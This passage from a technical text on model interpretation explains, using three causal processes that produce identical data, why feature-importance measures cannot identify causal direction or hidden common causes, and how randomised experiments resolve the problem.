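The first condition is the hardest to meet, because the common causes may not be in the data. Consider one feature $X$ and three possible processes, all with normal distributions:

| Process | Variance of each noise term | Rise in $Y$ if we raise $X$ by 1 |
|---|---|---|
| $X$ affects $Y$: $Y = 0.5X + \text{noise}$ | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| $Y$ affects $X$: $X = 0.5Y + \text{noise}$ | 1.5 | 0 |
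| $U$ affects both: $X = U + \text{noise}$, $Y = U + \text{noise}$ | 1 | 0 |

Let $U$ have variance 1, and let the cause in each of the first two processes, whether $X$ or $Y$, have variance 2. Then $X$ and $Y$ each have variance 2 and their covariance is 1 in all three processes, so the processes produce exactly the same distribution of data. The regression function is $0.5X$ in each. PD spread, FIRM, Sobol indices, SHAP values and LOCO scores depend only on the data and a model fitted to them, so they must also be the same for all three. More rows or a better learner therefore can't show which process generated the data.

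The second process is like a symptom. Ewald and colleagues point out that a symptom may be strongly associated with a disease, but treating it doesn't cure the disease. Zhu and Apley take an example of a missing cause from a book by Pearl and Dana Mackenzie. Citrus fruit protected sailors from scurvy, so a regression of scurvy on citrus consumption would have found a strong effect. But boiled citrus juice didn't protect them, because boiling degrades vitamin C, which caused the protection. A study that also measured vitamin C would probably have been more accurate.

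An experiment that assigns $X_j$ at random avoids the problem of common causes. Differences between the group means $E[Y \mid X_j]$ are then causal effects, including any effect that passes through other features. If the three processes above were competing theories, we could assign $X$ at random and see whether $Y$ responds. The FIRM of $X$ in the new data would be greater than zero only under the first process.
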